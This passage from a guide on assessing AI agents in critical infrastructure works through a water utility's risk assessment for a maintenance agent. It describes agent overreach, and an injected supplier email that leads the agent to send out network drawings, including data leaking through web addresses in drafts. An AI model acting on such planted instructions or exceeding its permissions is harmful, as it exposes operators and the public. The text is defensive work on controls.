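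In the US, whether an operator must report an agent's misbehaviour depends on the sector. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers events that jeopardise systems or information "without lawful authority". A lawyer could argue that an agent had authority because the operator gave it the account it used, or that it lacked authority because nobody approved what it did with the account. The duty to report starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The version CISA proposed in 2024 included water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. CISA later delayed the final rule to 2026, so an operator should check whether it is in force.

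Other US rules require some operators to report large disruptions, even those caused by a fault. Electric utilities must report large losses of supply to the Department of Energy, and telephone companies must report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission.

Several of these deadlines will pass before anyone knows the cause. An operator should report the effects it can confirm, state that an AI agent was involved and that the cause is unknown, and correct the report later. If an operator is unsure whether it must report, reporting voluntarily to CISA or the sector's information-sharing centre is usually safer, because an attack on the agent may look like a malfunction for the first few days.

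A utility may need to tell customers before it tells the regulator, especially if the water is unsafe to drink. *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications* (Edwards, 2026) describes separate advice from September on communicating during IT and OT outages. A utility should draft its customer messages in advance and keep a way to send them that doesn't depend on the agent.

### When someone else's agent causes the harm

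An operator can also be the victim of someone else's agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response for cloud systems, and so has a commercial interest in victims preparing for such incidents.

The text only partly supports the criticism that the ten practices ignore victims. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations that run agents to give affected third parties a way to report an incident, and the eighth practice is to coordinate with those parties. But all ten are addressed to the organisation whose agent misbehaved, and none is written for a water company that finds an unknown agent in its network.

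A company that another organisation's agent has broken into can follow ordinary incident response guidance, because from its side the event is an intrusion like any other. But it won't have the other organisation's records, and it may not know whom to call. It may also hear nothing for days. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. An operator can reduce these problems by publishing a security contact that someone checks daily and by keeping its own network logs for several months. If it can identify the agent's owner, it should immediately ask the owner to confirm that the agent has stopped, list everything the agent touched, and preserve the full record.

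## What does the assessment look like for one agent?

This example uses an invented water utility that serves 60,000 people from one treatment plant and six pumping stations. Its numbers are illustrative, but the incidents at other plants described below are real. A vendor offers the utility a hosted agent that reads sensor history, equipment manuals and supplier emails and drafts maintenance work orders. The vendor also proposes a later version that would change chemical dosing settings.

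The utility first asks whether the maintenance work needs an agent. Of last year's 400 jobs, 260 followed a calendar that the existing scheduling software handles. The other 140 began with an odd reading or a supplier's notice, and a planner spent about two hours researching each one, or about 280 hours in total. The research steps varied too much for a script, so the utility assesses the agent for these 140 jobs only.

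### The workflow and its untrusted sources

A run starts when a reading leaves its usual range or a supplier's email arrives:

1. The agent looks up the equipment's readings in a copy of the sensor history, which the plant sends to the office network every 15 minutes.
2. It searches the manuals and old service reports for a likely cause.
3. It searches the maintenance mailbox for notices about the part.
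4. If the results don't fit together, it goes back to any of these sources with a new search.
5. It drafts a work order and saves a note about the equipment for later runs.

Step 4 makes this a level 3 agent, and the assessor can't list every path it might take. In the vendor's standard installation, the agent's account can also edit work orders, release them to crews and email suppliers.

| Source | Who can write to it | Mark in the taint trace |
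|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails | Anyone who knows the address | Untrusted |
| Manuals | Manufacturers, and staff who download the files | Untrusted until someone confirms where the file came from |
| Old service reports | Contractors | Untrusted |
| Sensor history | Plant equipment, and anyone who can reach a controller | In doubt |
| The agent's own notes | The agent, after reading any of the above | Untrusted |

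While drawing the network, an engineer finds a cellular modem that the dosing equipment supplier installed for remote support. This gives the team reason to doubt the sensor history, which they had expected to trust. CISA has warned that attackers who target water utilities' controllers also target such modems, including at utilities with mature security.

The agent can read outside text, search internal documents, keep memory, send email, and create, edit and release work orders. The documents it can search include the utility's network drawings, so a single email from an outsider could lead it to find the drawings and send them out. The second proposal would also let the agent write to a dosing controller.

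### How dosing works, and what has gone wrong at real plants

The plant adds sodium hydroxide, also called lye, to raise the water's pH and make it less corrosive to pipes. The controller calculates how fast the dosing pump should run:

*pump rate = water flow × dose ÷ strength of the solution*

During the day, the flow is 400 cubic metres an hour, the dose is 12 grams per cubic metre, and each litre of solution contains 750 grams of lye. The pump therefore delivers 6.4 litres an hour. An analyser downstream measures the pH, and the controller adjusts the dose until the reading matches the target of 8.0.

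The size of the pump limits how large an overdose can be, but this limit is weakest at night, when the fewest staff are on duty. At its maximum rate of 10 litres an hour, the pump gives a dose of about 19 grams per cubic metre by day. At night the flow falls to 160 cubic metres an hour, and the same pump rate gives about 47 grams per cubic metre.

The best-known dosing incident happened in Oldsmar, Florida, on 5 February 2021. According to CyOTE (2025), a research programme at Idaho National Laboratory, an intruder with remote access changed the sodium hydroxide setting from 100 to 11,100 parts per million at a plant serving 15,000 customers. WaterISAC's *Malicious Actor Compromises U.S. Water Treatment Plant, Changes Chemical Level* describes an intrusion of about five minutes, during which a staff member saw the mouse moving and immediately reversed the change. The water would have taken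 24 to 36 hours to reach the distribution system, and the plant had further quality checks before release. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* reports that staff corrected the setting before the supervisory software raised an alarm.

The cause is disputed. Oldsmar's former city manager said in 2023 that investigators had found no evidence of outside access and that an employee had probably made the change by mistake. Either way, the plant relied on somebody noticing a hundredfold change on a screen. A smaller change that an agent made through its own account would be much easier to miss.

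US agencies responded by advising water utilities to install "independent cyber-physical safety systems", according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Florida Hack Exposes Danger to Water Systems* (2021). These systems prevent dangerous conditions even if someone has taken over the control system. Examples include a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose and a second pH analyser that cuts the pump's power without going through the controller.

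The attacks of July 2026 are a good reason to keep that analyser separate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a CISA advisory on Iranian hackers who altered controllers' programs so that equipment could become unsafe without warning to staff. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents in at least seven states from 27 July, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. Hackers disrupted controls in more than 30 Minnesota communities, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

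CISA later counted more than 100 targeted systems in July. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), the agency did not describe any of the attacks as significantly disruptive. But CISA's own alert mentions boil-water notices and sustained manual operation, which a small utility would probably consider significant.

These attackers reached exposed controllers directly, so the attacks are weak evidence of how often someone will try to manipulate an agent. They do show that attackers target small water utilities. Attackers also use AI-assisted scripts to find vulnerable Siemens controllers, according to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*, so a utility can't rely on obscurity for protection.

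### The first scores

Before scoring anything, the utility defines its scales and the highest likelihood it will accept at each level of impact:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Highest likelihood accepted at this impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in ten years | A few minutes of staff time | 5 |
| 2 | Less than once a year | A wasted crew visit | 3 |
| 3 | Up to once a month | A damaged pump, leaked drawings, or safe water that misses the plant's own targets | 2 |
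| 4 | Up to once a week | A district without water, or a notice to boil water | 1 |
| 5 | More than once a week | Unsafe water or a serious injury | None without the chief executive's approval |

STPA, the method for finding harm that no single component causes, reveals a risk in the work-order proposal that the team had missed. The unsafe control action is an order to calibrate the pH analyser while the dosing controller is in automatic mode. The agent drafts the order from the analyser's manual, which explains how to lift out the probe and place it in a test solution of pH 7 but doesn't mention this plant's controller.

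A contractor follows the order and puts the probe in the test solution. The controller reads 7.0, well below its target, and speeds up the dosing pump although the water hasn't changed. A low-pH alarm sounds, which staff expect during a calibration, but the water's real pH is rising. If the contractor leaves for an urgent job and the probe stays in the solution overnight, the dose could reach 47 grams per cubic metre.

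The team scores this scenario and four others, assuming the vendor's standard installation:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen drawings: an instruction in an email makes the agent send out network drawings | 3: two campaigns a year of 20 emails, at 5% success per email, would succeed about 1.3 times a year | 3: the drawings would help someone plan an intrusion |
| False notice: a forged or mistaken service notice doubles the time between oil changes, and the agent releases orders that follow it | 3: the utility expects about five such notices a year | 3: the bearings of a main pump could fail |
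| Healthy pumps, with no attacker: refitted pumps vibrate differently, and the agent sends crews to repair them | 4: refits are common, and staff expect 20 wasted visits a year | 2: each one costs a crew visit |
| Calibration, found by STPA | 2: most technicians would put the controller on hold, so a slip is likely every few years | 5: the water could become unsafe to drink |
| Wrong dosing target, second proposal only: a supplier recommends pH 11 for cleaning filter membranes, and the agent applies it to drinking water | 3: staff change the target about 100 times a year, and the agent might get 3% wrong | 5: the alarm compares the reading with the target, so a wrong target also misleads the alarm |

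The healthy pumps scenario is an example of model drift. CISA and its partners warn that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, and the risk in their predictive maintenance example is replacing equipment too early.

The 3% in the last row is a guess, because nobody has tested the agent on dosing. The other likelihoods are also rough, but the team can compare them with past emails, refits and calibrations.

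### Choosing controls and checking that they work

| Control | Scenario | Life-cycle stage | Responsible party | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An account that can create drafts but can't release orders or send email | Stolen drawings, false notice, calibration | Deployment | Operator, using the vendor's list of permissions | Attempts to release an order and send an email both fail |
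| Network drawings kept out of the agent's search | Stolen drawings | Deployment | Operator | Searches for 20 drawings from the agent's account find none |
| Plain-text drafts that load nothing from the web | Stolen drawings | Design | Developer | A draft containing a planted web address makes no outside connection when staff open it |
| A call to the supplier, on a number already on file, about any changed part, interval or setting | False notice | Operation | Operator's planners | Planners catch 18 of 20 false notices in an unannounced test |
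| A second measurement, such as motor power, before the agent drafts a repair | Healthy pumps | Development | Vendor | In a replay of last year's data, wrong drafts fall from 20 to 12 |
| A hold on the dosing controller before any work on its instruments | Calibration | Deployment | Operator | The work-order software blocks ten test orders that lack the control room's confirmation |
| A second pH analyser that cuts the pump's power | Calibration, wrong target | Deployment | Operator's OT engineers | The pump stops when a technician puts the second probe in a pH 10 solution |
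| A fixed range of 7.8 to 8.2 for the target | Wrong target | Deployment | Operator's OT engineers | The controller refuses test values outside the range |

Plain text matters because some programs fetch pictures from the web when they display a message. A manipulated agent could put confidential data in a picture's web address, and the data would leave the utility as soon as a planner opened the draft.

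The second analyser also needs calibration. The utility never calibrates both on the same day, because the plant would then have no reliable pH reading.

The FBI recommends another physical safeguard, which is to keep the key switch on a controller in the "run" position. This blocks changes to the controller's program. It usually wouldn't block a wrong pH target, because staff must be able to change the target while the plant is running.

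### The second scores

| Scenario | First likelihood and impact | Second likelihood and impact | Highest likelihood accepted | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen drawings | 3 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 | Yes |
| False notice | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Healthy pumps | 4 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 3 | Yes, just |
| Calibration | 2 and 5 | 1 and 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Wrong dosing target | 3 and 5 | 3 and 3 | 2 | No |

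If the agent has no email tool and its drafts load nothing from the web, it has no obvious way to send documents out, so the theft becomes much less likely. Removing the drawings from its search also lowers the impact, because the agent could then leak only manuals and service records.

The call to the supplier affects only the likelihood, because a pump that goes too long without an oil change would suffer the same damage as before. Planners missed 10% of the test notices, so with five false notices a year, about one would get through every two years. The second measurement also affects only the likelihood, because each wasted visit would still have the same impact.

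For the calibration, the hold makes an overdose less likely, and the second analyser limits the harm if somebody forgets the hold.

The controls on dosing lower the impact because they keep the pH from becoming dangerous, but they don't lower the likelihood because the agent could still choose the wrong target within the permitted range. At an impact of 3, the utility accepts a likelihood of 2 at most, but the likelihood of this scenario stays at 3.

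### The decision

The head of maintenance accepts the remaining risk of the work-order agent in writing, for one year. It should save 280 hours of research, less about 35 hours for checking drafts and 78 for upkeep, leaving 167. The acceptance has six conditions:

- The agent drafts no orders for dosing equipment until the second analyser has passed its test.
- The utility removes the supplier's modem and sends any remote access it still needs through a managed gateway, as CISA advises in SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*.
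- The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model.
- The vendor tells the utility if it finds signs that the agent can give improper advice, a disclosure that CISA and its partners recommend.
- The vendor doesn't train models on the utility's sensor data, because a trained model could retain information about the plant long after the readings have lost their use.
- The utility counts wasted crew visits for at least six months before it widens the agent's access.

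Six months is long enough to show reasonably clearly whether wasted visits are within the tolerance of one a month. If the true rate were two a month, the utility would have about a 24% chance of seeing no more than two wasted visits in the first two months, but only about a 5% chance of seeing no more than six in six months.

The utility refuses to let the agent change dosing settings. The score is above the tolerance, and a wrong target could make the water unsafe, so this is the kind of safety decision that CISA and its partners would keep away from LLMs. The agent would also save only about eight hours a year, since staff change the target about 100 times a year and each change takes five minutes. Most changes are needed because the mix of river and well water has changed, so a table of targets for different mixes, stored in the existing controller, could handle most changes without a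 language model.

The agent may still suggest a target, which staff enter by hand. This is safe enough only if staff check the suggestion properly. In Yan's study, people approved 46% of overreaching actions under automated review. If staff approved wrong suggestions at the same rate and the agent made three a year, about 1.4 wrong targets a year would reach the controller, and the likelihood would stay at 3. If staff instead compared each suggestion with the chemist's table and caught nine in ten of the wrong ones, the figure would fall to 0.3 a year and the likelihood to 2. The utility therefore allows suggestions only once the table exists.

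### Changing the assumptions

If an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox, forged notices come from a genuine address and pass every check on the sender. A call to the number on file can still expose a forgery, but if the attacker sends 30 false notices a year and planners miss 10% of them, three get through. The likelihood rises to 3, which is above the tolerance.

The utility can keep the agent if it stops the agent from reading the supplier's emails until the supplier has secured its mailbox. If 35 of the 140 jobs usually start with an email, planners would have to research those themselves, which would take 70 hours over a full year. The agent would still save time on the rest. The compromised mailbox makes the dosing refusal more important, because a forged recommendation could look exactly like the supplier's usual advice.

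If someone altered this plant's dosing controller, the sensor history might still look normal, in which case the agent would draft nothing. The FBI reports that at least one organisation found altered controller programs after it noticed discrepancies across several sites. It also warns that when a third party sets up similar networks for many customers, attackers may be able to repeat a successful attack.

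The decision on work orders still stands in this case, as long as nobody treats the agent as an alarm. The second analyser can still stop the pump, and staff have to keep testing water samples by hand. Engineers should also compare the controller's program with a known good copy before they turn the key to "run", because the switch locks in whatever program is already there.

A model update affects only some scores. The agent's account can't send email or release orders whichever model the vendor uses, so the score for stolen drawings doesn't change. The score for healthy pumps depends on the model. If a replay with the new version produces three wrong drafts a month instead of one, the likelihood returns to 4, and the utility should stay on the old version or stop using the drafts.

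A better model could also bring the score for dosing changes within tolerance. The likelihood would fall to 2 if the model made fewer than one wrong change a year, which at 100 changes a year means an error rate below 1%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 error-free suggestions, or three years at the current pace. Even then, the agent would save only eight hours a year, so the utility would still do better with the table.
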